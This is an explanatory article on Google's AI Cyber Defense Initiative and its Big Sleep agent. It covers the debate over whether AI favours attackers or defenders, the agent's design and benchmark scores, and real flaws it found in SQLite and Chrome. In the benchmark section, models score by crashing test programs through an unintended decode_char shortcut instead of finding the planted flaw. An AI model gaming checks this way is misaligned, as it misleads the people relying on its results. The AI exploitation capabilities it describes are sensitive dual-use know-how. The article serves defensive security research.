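# Google's AI Cyber Defense Initiative and the Big Sleep vulnerability-finding agent

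## The 2024 initiative and Google's argument that AI favours defenders

The AI Cyber Defense Initiative is a package of funding, free software and policy proposals that Google announced at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. Google argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could end the long-standing advantage of attackers over the people who defend computer systems. Later that year, two Google teams, Project Zero and Google DeepMind, built an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws in real software. They first called it Naptime and then Big Sleep, and Google now lists it among the tools it uses to try to find flaws before attackers do.

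### Flaws, patches and disclosure

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make the software do what its owner does not want, such as hand over private files or run a stranger's code. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability. The usual remedy for a vulnerability is a patch, a correction that the software's maker publishes and each user must install. Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day if attackers know about it or use it before a fix is available, and an n-day once it is public, usually with a fix that many users have not yet installed.

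Researchers look for vulnerabilities by reading code and by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs until it crashes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes the usual stages after a vulnerability is found. The finder privately tells the software's maker, who confirms the flaw, writes and tests a fix, and publishes it with an advisory that attackers can also read. The advisory typically gives the flaw a CVE number, which identifies its entry in a public catalogue. Users must then find out whether they run the affected version, test the new one against their own systems and roll it out.

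Project Zero is a team of Google researchers who look for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including other companies' products. They give makers 90 days before publishing details. Google DeepMind is the company's AI laboratory. The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks attackers and the flaws they use.

### What Google announced in Munich

Much of the package was already under way. Google security executives Venables and Hansen (2024) announced it in *How AI can strengthen digital security* and included more than $5 billion of spending on European data centres between 2019 and the end of 2024. Five of those six years had already passed, and the data centres serve Google's cloud customers in general. The $15 million seminar programme, which helps universities train students from underserved communities in cybersecurity, began in 2023, and the announcement extended it to all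 of Europe.

The new items were smaller. Google took 17 start-ups from Britain, the United States and the European Union into a programme that offers security firms AI tools and help with expanding abroad. It also put $2 million into research grants and partnerships, the only sum in the announcement that was clearly new money. Recipients included researchers at the University of Chicago, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, among others. Their subjects included verifying code, how AI can help attackers, and language models that better resist attack.

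Google also open-sourced Magika, a tool that uses AI to identify a file's true type, an early step in detecting malware. Google was already using it in Gmail, Drive and its malware-scanning service, VirusTotal. According to Google, Magika was 30% more accurate overall than conventional methods, and up to 95% more precise on hard-to-identify types such as JavaScript.

Venables and Hansen set no target for flaws fixed or attacks prevented, so the commitments give little basis for judging the initiative. In 2026, Google's advice to customers still included the Secure AI Framework, an older element of the initiative that sets out practices for building AI systems securely.

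Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the conference that AI "counterintuitively, strengthens our defense on cybersecurity", according to TechRadar's *Google CEO says that AI tips the scales in favor of defenders*. Google's white paper *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) contains the reasoning behind that remark.

### Why attackers have had the edge

Google starts from the defender's dilemma, the idea that a defender must succeed every time while an attacker need succeed only once. It concedes that such slogans are "often over-simplified" and looks for the underlying causes. The engineers who designed the internet's basic protocols wanted data to arrive reliably and gave little thought to checking who sent it. Software has since grown in layers, each hiding the complexity of the one below without removing it, and flaws arise where the layers meet.

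Google also describes three asymmetries between attackers and defenders. The first is in resources, because millions of organisations hold something worth stealing but most have no IT staff, let alone security specialists. The second is in attention, because a large company must prepare for dozens of kinds of attack and sort through many alerts, while an attacker can concentrate on one target and wait for a mistake. The third is in information, because an attacker can find an unknown flaw in common software (a zero-day), tell nobody and use it for years. More than 40% of the zero-days Google discovered in 2022 were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities.

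Scholars discuss this problem as the offence-defence balance, which compares what attackers must spend to succeed with what defenders must spend to stop them. The concept comes from the study of war, where a rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's force. Many people believe computer networks favour the attacker instead. Lohn (2025) reviewed the literature for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* and found that scholars lean towards this view but have not reached a consensus.

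### Expertise for organisations that have none

Google first argued that AI should add more expertise on the defending side, because every attacker already has some skill while tens of thousands of small organisations have almost none. It cited early workplace studies in which inexperienced staff gained more from AI than skilled staff did. Google expected small firms to get AI through their devices, browsers and cloud services rather than by buying and running a separate product, much as cloud hosting already moves the job of patching servers from the customer to the provider.

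The premise counts only current attackers, but AI can also give skill to people who want to attack and cannot. Like small firms, these people start with no skill. Murphy and Stone argue that a shortage of trained attackers has limited the number of attacks more than any shortage of weak targets. Software companies pay well for the same skills, and the police sometimes catch attackers. A badly defended firm can go unharmed for years because nobody has found the time to attack it. If an AI system does most of the work, each additional attack requires less effort, and firms that were not worth attacking become worthwhile targets.

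Murphy and Stone call these firms trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, leave security posts poorly staffed and install patches late. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. None of these measures requires AI. A firm that has not yet adopted two-factor authentication is unlikely to be an early adopter of an AI security analyst, however good the analyst is.

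Delivering security improvements through platforms partly solves this problem. A browser that updates itself protects people who never made a decision about security, and Murphy and Stone accept that trailing-edge firms will benefit when their suppliers ship better code. They also expect AI to help firms keep an accurate list of the machines and software they run, which many cannot do now. But each company's network is different, so firms will need money and staff to adapt such a tool to their own systems. Platform providers also cannot update old applications that firms wrote for themselves.

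According to an essay in Lawfare, defensive AI helps most at big, well-funded institutions, because larger organisations have larger networks and so more data, and AI models tend to perform better with more data. This is nearly the reverse of the distribution of benefits Google forecast.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

Google's second, bolder claim was that it expected AI able to find vulnerabilities to reduce zero-day attacks, not bring the wave of them that some commentators feared. At present, one person working alone can discover a dangerous flaw before the largest technology companies do, and keep it secret. Software that searches code more thoroughly than people can would let makers find the same flaw first. The argument depends on makers seeing their code before anyone else does, so they could run the search while still building the product and keep the flaw from ever reaching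 users.

Google's evidence in 2024 was modest. Its Gemini model had fixed 15% of the bugs that sanitizer tools found during testing, which came to hundreds of patches. A sanitizer monitors a program as it runs and reports errors such as reading outside the permitted memory, so these bugs had already been located before Gemini fixed them. Google had also used Gemini to write new fuzz tests for more than 120 open-source projects, which raised coverage, the share of a program's code that testing exercises, by up to 30%. One of the tests exposed a memory error that an input of a single space character could trigger. Higher coverage makes flaws more likely to be found, but it doesn't measure how many there are, and neither result shows whether the same model would help defenders more than attackers.

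Google acknowledged that a system which finds vulnerabilities for defenders to fix can also find them for attackers to exploit, and that without careful steering AI might lead only to another arms race. It also conceded that the end point of its plan, networks that can detect and repair their own weaknesses, did not yet exist.

The value of a head start depends partly on how many flaws each side finds. Lohn imagines a strong defending system that finds and closes one million likely ways in, and a weak attacking system that finds only one thousand. The attacker still gets in if even one of its thousand is not among the defender's million. If the defender has closed 99.9% of all flaws, and the attacker's thousand are a random sample of all flaws, the chance that at least one is still open is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the defender has closed 99.99%, the chance is still about 10%.

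The result changes if two AI systems searching the same code tend to find the same flaws. Lohn notes that a stronger system might find everything a weaker one finds and more. The weaker attacker's thousand flaws would then all be useless, and only an equally capable attacker would get in. An intrusion may also need several flaws in sequence, and every failed attempt risks revealing a technique to the defender.

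Whether AI favours defenders also depends on whether the supply of flaws runs out. Murphy and Stone discuss a 2019 result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on what happens as attackers and defenders both invest more. Extra investment favours the attacker at low levels, because the defender has probably missed whatever the attacker finds, but favours the defender at high levels, because a fixed system has a finite number of flaws and a thorough enough search can find them all. This is the best theoretical support for Google's position, but real software keeps changing, and AI is adding more of it. Lohn notes that people have so far discovered vulnerabilities at a rate consistent with an endless supply. He thinks attackers probably gain more if AI makes undiscovered flaws plentiful, but that defenders could regain the advantage if much more capable AI could write software with a mathematical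 proof of its security.

### A fix helps only those who install it

After a flaw is found, defenders still have to patch every affected system. The WannaCry worm spread in 2017, two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. It encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. The credit agency Equifax learned of a critical flaw in March of the same year and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax didn't notice the breach for 76 days. An audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory of machines.

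Murphy and Stone use both stories to argue that most systems are exposed because fixes are installed late, not because they are written slowly. By Project Zero's own count, vendors already fix 96.9% of the flaws it reports to them before its deadline. AI is helping attackers exploit the delay that follows. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, one of the two exploited several serious vulnerabilities within hours, working only from the CVE descriptions and the record of code changes. This is a problem for Google's plan, because each flaw that defenders find and vendors fix in software already in use becomes an n-day for everyone who has not patched, so a large increase in defensive finds also means a large increase in n-days.

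Some users delay patches for practical reasons. Hospitals and airlines cannot restart their systems at will, and a bad patch can do the damage it was meant to prevent. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. Attackers, by contrast, can use tools that often fail, as long as the failures do not expose them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no standard method for checking the quality of AI security tools, which makes them hard for defenders in critical sectors to adopt, while attackers face no such constraint.

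Defenders have advantages too, and Lohn gives nine arguments for each side. Defenders design the systems under attack. They can slow down suspicious connections, lock an account after too many wrong passwords, or require a person's approval before anything deletes or encrypts important files. Being faster helps an attacker little against these deliberate delays. Defenders also outnumber attackers and share what they learn.

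Lohn does not say whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall. His shorter policy brief, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), concludes that defenders could gain more than attackers if AI performs defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep pace with new discoveries, but calls that outcome "far from guaranteed". He wants funders to reward AI that does simple jobs without error and to pay for live patching, which repairs a system without restarting it. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more pessimistic. It argues that AI has traditionally helped defenders, but that newer models might help attackers disproportionately, partly because the most capable ones are increasingly expensive to run.

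Despite these objections, a company like Google could still have a head start, because it controls its code and can update its products quickly. The objections are much stronger against the broader claim that AI will give defenders in general a decisive advantage.

### What Google asked of governments

Google also used the white paper to lobby governments, basing its requests on the claim that regulation restricts defenders but not attackers. It asked governments to let companies keep training models on publicly available data. It believed that defenders had a better supply of security data than attackers, but called the advantage "tenuous", since some attackers would build better models than some defenders and others would steal or subvert models. It asked that individuals have no right to opt out of AI security functions, because one compromised account can endanger everyone else on a network.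 It opposed restrictions on AI security tools in critical infrastructure and the public sector, and wanted procurement rules that would let organisations in those sectors buy the tools faster. It thought human oversight should vary with the risk of the task.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports part of Google's argument. Defensive and offensive work use many of the same methods, and broad restrictions can slow defenders while attackers can switch to openly available models that nobody supervises. Google's request about critical infrastructure is harder to accept in full, because a power company has reasons for caution beyond bad rules where no one can yet certify that an AI tool is reliable.

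Google has a commercial stake in whether AI favours defenders. It sells cloud services, threat intelligence, security software and, through its subsidiary Mandiant, consulting, so faster procurement of AI security tools would expand its market. Most of the white paper's practical examples come from these products.

### How Google's people have restated the claim

By October 2025 Heather Adkins, a senior Google security figure, was emphasising the danger of AI. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay for the trade publication CSO, Adkins and the security specialists Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote that the balance had long favoured attackers and that AI agents now "threaten to tip the scales completely". People had assumed that they would have time to patch after a flaw became known, but Adkins, Evron and Schneier thought this was no longer true. Google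 had quoted Schneier in 2024 to support its view that machine learning suits the tedious work of searching code.

Adkins and colleagues hoped AI would help defenders in four overlapping phases. It would first make vulnerability researchers more productive. Companies would then make this research routine, and later build discovery and repair into software development so that flaws are removed before release. In the last phase, organisations would patch the software they run without waiting for its maker. That would reduce the kind of delay that led to the Equifax breach, though Adkins and colleagues noted that it raises questions about whether the patches are correct and who is liable if they are not. They labelled all four phases speculation, which was much more cautious than Google's language in Munich.

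The following spring, Google Cloud's chief operating officer took a middle position in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026). He still expected the 2024 forecast to hold in the long run, with developers eventually building AI flaw-finding into their work and code becoming harder to exploit than ever. But he warned of "a critical window of risk" before then, in which attackers use the same abilities against software that nobody has hardened yet. He wrote that patching at human speed could not keep up, and that most organisations had been unable to fix every known vulnerability even before AI added to the number. He advised less prepared organisations to start by scanning the systems they already covered and listing the machines they owned. The article ended with a list of Google security products.

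The restatement is a concession on most of the critics' points about timing. It also leaves open how long the window will last, and therefore how much damage attackers will do before the safer code arrives.

Google has since tried to lengthen the defenders' head start by controlling access to its models. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* that in October 2026 Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which is strong at finding and exploiting flaws, first to vetted defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google was thus acting on its own 2024 request that defenders have the best models. But deSouza had written in April that wider availability of such models was inevitable. By November, in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google was warning that attackers were shifting to autonomous attacks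 and offering its AI Threat Defense product against them.

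## How Big Sleep works and what controlled tests show

Project Zero began working on an AI vulnerability-finder in mid-2023, before Google announced its initiative. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two of the team's researchers, published the design in June 2024. They called it Naptime because it might let them nap while it did their jobs. Naptime is an agent, a language model that can use software tools and act on the results. They modelled it on a human researcher, who reads code, guesses what could go wrong, tests the guess and tries again.

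### The agent's tools

Naptime gives the language model four tools. A code browser shows the source of any function or variable and lists the places that use it, so the model can trace data through a large program without reading all of it. A Python tool runs short scripts in a sealed-off sandbox to do exact calculations and build complicated inputs. A debugger runs the target program on those inputs and can pause it to inspect its state. A reporter lets the model either report success or end the attempt.

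When the agent reports success, a separate component, the controller, checks the result and accepts it only if the input has the required effect, typically a crash. Glazunov and Brand compiled the target with AddressSanitizer, which turns many otherwise unnoticed memory errors into crashes that the controller can detect.

Automatic checking matters because language models can write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. Josh Aas recalls in ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that most of the AI-generated reports open-source projects received in 2025 were probably "slop". (ISRG, the Internet Security Research Group, is the non-profit behind the web certificate service Let's Encrypt.) By 2026, Aas writes, such reports usually pointed to a real bug, though they still often misstated its severity. With an input that crashes the program, a developer does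 not have to judge whether a report is believable. Glazunov and Brand think this is a large part of why fuzzing caught on more widely than static analysis, which examines code without running it.

Checking also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would work through several theories about a program in one run, but this proved very inefficient. Instead, they start many independent runs, and the controller picks out any that succeed. An agent that finds a given flaw in 10% of runs has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding it at least once in 20 runs. Without the controller, a person would have to read 20 reports to find the right one.

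However, a crash test cannot detect flaws that don't cause crashes. For example, a program may show one customer another customer's files without crashing. Security researchers call this a logic bug, because the software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

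### Looking for variants of old flaws

Project Zero built Naptime mainly to automate variant analysis, the search for flaws similar to one already found and fixed. The researcher studies the fix, works out the programmer's mistake, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. This is easier for a language model than an open-ended search, because the old flaw suggests what to look for and where to start.

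Variant analysis matters to defenders because attackers use it too. ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* quotes the team as writing in late 2024 that attackers were still exploiting variants of patched flaws and that fuzzing was "not succeeding at catching such variants". The team added that looking for variants by hand was cost-effective for attackers. An agent that does the same work cheaply could therefore help whichever side runs it first on a new patch.

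### The 2024 benchmark

Glazunov and Brand tested Naptime on Meta's benchmark *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). It generates most of its small test programs at random so that models could not have memorised the answers. In the buffer-overflow tests, the model must supply an input too long for the memory set aside for it, so that the excess overwrites a number stored next to it. The model scores 0.5 for overwriting the number and 1.0 for overwriting it with the right value. In the advanced memory-corruption tests, which include other kinds of memory error, the model must make the program crash.

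Models did badly in Meta's own trials, and most scored zero on buffer overflows. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand blamed the format of the test. Meta gave the model a whole source file and asked for the crashing input immediately, without letting it reason first or run anything.

In one of their examples, the program expects a number, then a length, then a string of that length, which it copies into a space of only 32 bytes. Under Meta's prompt, GPT-4 replied with a row of Bs and As. The program would have read four of the As as a length of more than a billion characters and rejected the string as too short, without crashing. GPT-4's general approach was right, but the test format gave it no way to discover its mistake.

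With Naptime, the best buffer-overflow score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and the best advanced memory-corruption score from 0.24 to 0.76. The lower scores are from Meta's tests, with one attempt at each challenge, and the higher ones are from Project Zero's, with up to 20. A score at 10 or 20 attempts counts only the model's best result on each challenge. The table shows the effects of the tools and of repetition separately. The plain-prompt scores for the memory-corruption tests are from runs with AddressSanitizer.

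| Test and model | Plain prompt, 1 attempt | Plain prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 10 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
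| Memory corruption (corrected), GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption (corrected), Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

On buffer overflows, the tools made a large difference even in a single run. GPT-4 Turbo scored far higher in one Naptime run than in 20 tries with the plain prompt, where every success earned only half credit. On memory corruption, the tools barely helped in a single run, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with them. Scores on those tests improved when models had both the tools and repeated attempts.

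The corrected rows exist because Glazunov and Brand found a shortcut that Meta had not intended. Many of the programs contained a function, decode_char, that deliberately halts when it reads anything other than a hexadecimal digit. A model could often crash the program by entering any other character, without finding the planted flaw. The controller counted this as a success because the program had crashed, but a crash does not prove that the model has found a security flaw. Once Glazunov and Brand removed the shortcut, the best score fell from 0.76 to 0.58.

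In the corrected scores, repeated attempts helped with some challenges but not others. If all the challenges were equally hard, a model that scored 0.22 in one attempt would reach about 0.99 in 20. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.58, failing about two-fifths of the challenges every time. On the uncorrected tests, doubling the step limit from 16 to 32 raised its score at 20 attempts from 0.60 to 0.76. When Glazunov and Brand told a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that it needed to exploit a vulnerability, its buffer-overflow score at 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

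These models are long out of date, but the team's reservations about the benchmark still apply to similar tests. Every puzzle contains a flaw that the model can reach through command-line input. Real researchers do not know whether a flaw exists, and they spend much of their time deciding where in a large system to look and working out how much of it an attacker could influence. Glazunov and Brand compared solving the puzzles to running a fuzzer on a spot that a human reviewer has already picked out. They thought such tools needed to improve substantially before they could affect Project Zero's daily work.

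### Big Sleep against a specialised fuzzer

Naptime became Big Sleep later in 2024, when Google DeepMind joined the project. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2024), the first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro. That autumn, Big Sleep found a flaw in the database software SQLite that the team could not rediscover by fuzzing (SecurityWeek, *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*). The team still believed a fuzzer built for the particular target would be at least as effective.

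Two years later, Project Zero tested something close to that belief. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli on V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that tests this kind of software by generating JavaScript programs. In *FUZZILLI*, Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023) aimed it at the compilers that turn JavaScript into fast machine code while a page is running. V8's developers have fuzzed it heavily for years, so the flaws that were easy to find were probably gone. Google owns both tools, and Groß helped create Fuzzilli.

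Google routinely runs Fuzzilli and Big Sleep to look for flaws in newly added code. Many copies of Fuzzilli run continuously, and the first usually pick up a change within hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the latest changes and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Google has built Big Sleep into the testing of all Chrome code changes, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*. Both tools send the bugs they find to ClusterFuzz, which sorts crashes and files bug reports. Groß counted the reports from April, when Big Sleep's automatic V8 runs began, to the end of September 2026.

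| Reports counted | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Labelled vulnerabilities, without duplicates or reports that needed no fix | 45 | 37 |

Big Sleep filed more reports than Fuzzilli, but many of its early ones concerned V8's configuration, such as a mechanism that did not yet properly block unsafe settings. These were real bugs with little effect on security. Counting only reports labelled as vulnerabilities excludes them and puts Fuzzilli well ahead.

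ClusterFuzz can count one flaw as several, because it recognises duplicates by where the crash occurred, and the same flaw can cause crashes in slightly different places. In one case it filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it the same day without any action by a developer, most likely because a fix for another report had also fixed the crash. Groß therefore kept only reports that led to at least one fix and that nobody had marked as a duplicate or as intended behaviour. This removed much of Fuzzilli's lead, since about half of Big Sleep's labelled vulnerabilities survived the filter, compared with about a fifth of Fuzzilli's.

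Groß calls the result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for Big Sleep. That is fair because a gap of eight between counts of this size could easily be due to chance. The result is still a clear improvement on 2024, when the team expected a specialised fuzzer to do at least as well as Big Sleep.

Groß does not compare costs. Google has done some work to make ClusterFuzz efficient but not Big Sleep, and it has tuned neither for the lowest cost per bug. The bug counts therefore do not show which tool a company with a fixed budget should buy. They also cover only V8, which has an unusually good fuzzer in Fuzzilli. Most software has nothing comparable, so an agent might have a larger advantage elsewhere, but results from V8 alone cannot confirm that.

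### How far the two methods overlap

Judging by Google's bug tracker, 25% of the specific bugs the two tools reported were the same. Groß warns that this comparison tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers may fix a flaw found by one tool before the other can find it. Project Zero therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to see which ones both methods could have found in principle. These experiments put the overlap at roughly 60%.

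Even the higher figure leaves many flaws that only one method can find, and Groß recommends that software makers use both. This also bears on Lohn's question of whether a defender's search makes an attacker's search useless. A company that relied on an AI agent alone would leave flaws for an attacker with a good fuzzer such as Fuzzilli, which is free to download. The comparison gives no figure for the overlap between two AI agents, and that overlap will matter more as attackers adopt such agents.

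Evidence from other projects suggests which flaws fuzzers miss. In a 2023 conference talk, Groß and Smith listed concurrency bugs, which depend on the exact timing of simultaneous operations, as hard to find by fuzzing. Logic bugs are also hard to find because fuzzers rely on crashes to guide their search. Fuzzers also struggle when an input must meet several precise conditions. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a flaw that appeared only when a web page used a special table setting and then added more than 65,535 rows. Fuzzers had missed it for years before Mozilla found it with one of Anthropic's models, so the case supports AI bug-finding in general more than Big Sleep in particular.

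A controlled test on Java programs supports the same conclusion. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes Gondar, which combines language-model agents with a fuzzer called Jazzer. Gondar exploited 35 of the 46 vulnerabilities that Jazzer missed on its own. The test also provides some of the cost evidence missing from the V8 comparison. Gondar's cheapest version exploited 27 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as the baseline, for $182 in total.

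There is less evidence about what AI agents miss. An agent tests theories it forms from reading code, so it is likely to overlook interactions that look harmless in the code. A fuzzer can find them without a theory by trying enough inputs. That would explain why Fuzzilli still finds flaws that Big Sleep does not, but this explanation is an inference from how the tools work.

### AI agents on both sides

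None of these tests includes an opponent. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) set AI agents against each other in 23 matches on the training platform Hack The Box. Two teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines, and each had to protect its own while breaking into the other's. One agent attacked and another defended, both using the model Claude Sonnet 4. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their machine's services stopped working.

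Across the 46 team results, defenders patched at least one vulnerability 54.3% of the time, while attackers got into the opposing machine 28.3% of the time. This difference was statistically significant, but many defenders broke something while patching, often by changing settings unrelated to the flaw. Only 23.9% patched a vulnerability and kept every service fully available, and only 15.2% also kept the attacker out for the whole match. Neither of these lower rates differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

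Balassone and colleagues describe this as near parity and offer it as a counterpoint to the view that AI inherently favours attackers. The sample is too small to establish parity. On the strictest definition of defence, the data fit anything from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers. The definitions also set a higher standard for defenders. Attackers failed to get in 72% of the time, but most of those cases did not count as a complete defence because the defender had patched nothing or had disrupted a service.

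The agents were weak by current standards and sometimes needed a person to redirect them. More than half the matches were draws, most often because neither side scored. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for Alias Robotics, which developed the agent software, and the paper ends with a call for defenders to adopt it.

A contest like this lets researchers compare how hard attack and defence are for the same model on the same machine in the same time. It can also reveal careless repairs that a count of patches would miss. But the rules remove most of the advantages that attackers and defenders have in practice. The defending agent fully controlled one machine and could change it immediately, whereas a hospital may have thousands of machines, some of them forgotten, and may need weeks to approve a patch. The attacking agent had 15 minutes to attack one assigned target. A criminal can spend months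 on a network or move on to a less protected company.

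## Flaws Google's AI has found in real software, and who fixes them

In October 2024, Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a small database engine that developers build into other software. Google Project Zero published a detailed account with extracts from the agent's working notes, so readers can follow how it found the flaw.

### The SQLite flaw of October 2024

The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. It gave the agent a change and the programmer's description of it, then asked it to look for related bugs that might remain in the current code.

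The flaw, which a one-line query could trigger, was in a function that handles queries on generate_series, a feature that produces a list of numbers as if they were rows in a table. When a query filters on a column, SQLite records the column's number, or −1 for the row identifier. The function subtracted 1 from this number to get a position in an array, which should have been 0, 1 or 2. For the row identifier the result was −2, so the program wrote to memory in front of the array. In the team's tests, this damaged a stored memory address that the program used moments later, an error that an attacker could probably exploit.

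The agent found this mistake indirectly. It started with a theory about two other functions, but its first test failed because it needed a module missing from that copy of SQLite. The agent substituted generate_series, and the new query crashed the program in a function it had not been studying. It explained the cause clearly only after the crash. Project Zero thought this resembled human research, in which understanding one bug often leads to another that is only loosely related.

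SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it had appeared in an official release. This is the head start Google had argued for in Munich. SQLite's code is public, so an attacker could have read the same change, but users of official releases were never exposed to the flaw.

Existing fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because it never tested the vulnerable code. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, tested a version of SQLite without generate_series, and another fuzzing setup used an older copy of the function that did not have the bug. Project Zero then ran a general-purpose fuzzer called AFL on a program that did contain the bug for 150 CPU-hours, about six days on a single processor core, without finding it. AFL is poorly suited to testing database queries because most of its random changes produce text that SQLite immediately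 rejects.

Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. It did not say how many code changes the agent had reviewed or how many runs had failed, so the discovery shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

### A claim to have stopped an attack

In July 2025 Google claimed to have found a second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, before attackers could exploit it. Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, wrote in *A summer of security* that only attackers had known of the flaw and that Google found it using threat intelligence and Big Sleep. He believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

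The flaw's public catalogue entry describes a memory error in SQLite versions before 3.50.2. Joyce (2025), who heads Google's threat intelligence group (GTIG), wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand to find the vulnerability. This suggests that GTIG had clues pointing towards SQLite and that the agent located the error.

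Google declined to identify the attackers or describe the clues. Walker and Joyce did not explain how Google knew that an attack was imminent, or whether the attackers had already used the flaw. Outsiders can check that SQLite had the flaw and that its developers fixed it, but they cannot check Google's claims about the attackers.

If the account is right, it is unusually good evidence for Google's side, because real attackers had found the flaw. It would also mean that the result depended heavily on threat intelligence that few defenders have. Google already had reason to think the flaw existed, so Big Sleep had a much narrower job than searching all of SQLite. The fix still had to reach the many programs that contain their own copy of SQLite.

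### From 20 flaws to hundreds

In August 2025 Google announced the first 20 vulnerabilities reported by Big Sleep, mostly in open-source software such as the media library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. Google said the agent found and reproduced each flaw by itself, and that a human expert reviewed each report before sending it.

The numbers for Chrome in 2026 are far larger. In Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the Chrome security team counts 1,072 security bugs fixed in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. That is an average of 536 per version, at least 11 times the earlier average.

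The total covers bugs from every source, including fuzzers and outside researchers, not just those AI found. Some of the increase came from outside Google. By March 2026 the Chrome team had received more bug reports that year than in all of 2025. Big Sleep had found bugs in V8 and in Chrome's graphics code in 2025, and early the next year the Chrome team built another system that used Gemini to search the rest of the browser. This system draws on Chrome's past vulnerabilities and full history of code changes. A second agent, the critic, uses developers' notes on which inputs each part of the program should trust.

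The newer system found a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. SecurityWeek identifies it as CVE-2026-3545, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. However, an attacker would first have needed another flaw to take over the part of Chrome that displays web pages. They could then have used this one to make the rest of the browser read files on the user's computer.

The figure closest to Big Sleep's own contribution is much smaller. The Chrome team credits Big Sleep and CodeMender, Google's patching agent, with blocking more than 20 vulnerabilities in new code during May 2026, before they reached users. At least one was critical.

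Chrome's release notes give later counts, but only for single releases. Google's *Stable channel update for desktop* (2026) lists 370 security fixes for a Chrome 151 release in July. Later notes list 327 for Chrome 152 in August (Google, 2026) and 230 for Chrome 153 in September. The fall might mean that the easier flaws are running out, which would support the theory that thorough searching eventually favours defenders. But three releases are too few to tell, and the fall could equally reflect a shorter time between releases, since Google was moving to a new version every two weeks.

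The notes also don't show how much AI contributed, because many entries credit Google without indicating whether a person, a fuzzer or an agent found the bug. Outsiders were still finding serious flaws. Google paid $25,000 for a critical one that a researcher reported in March, and the fix appeared in the August release.

### PageBreak and web applications

Big Sleep usually proves a flaw by causing a crash, but that method is little use for websites. Google's product security team built a separate agent, PageBreak, for the company's own web applications. Česáková (2026) reports in *Googleův PageBreak našel stovky chyb. Každou musel nejdřív dokázat* that PageBreak began as a pilot in November 2025, became a full internal tool in January 2026 and has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws.

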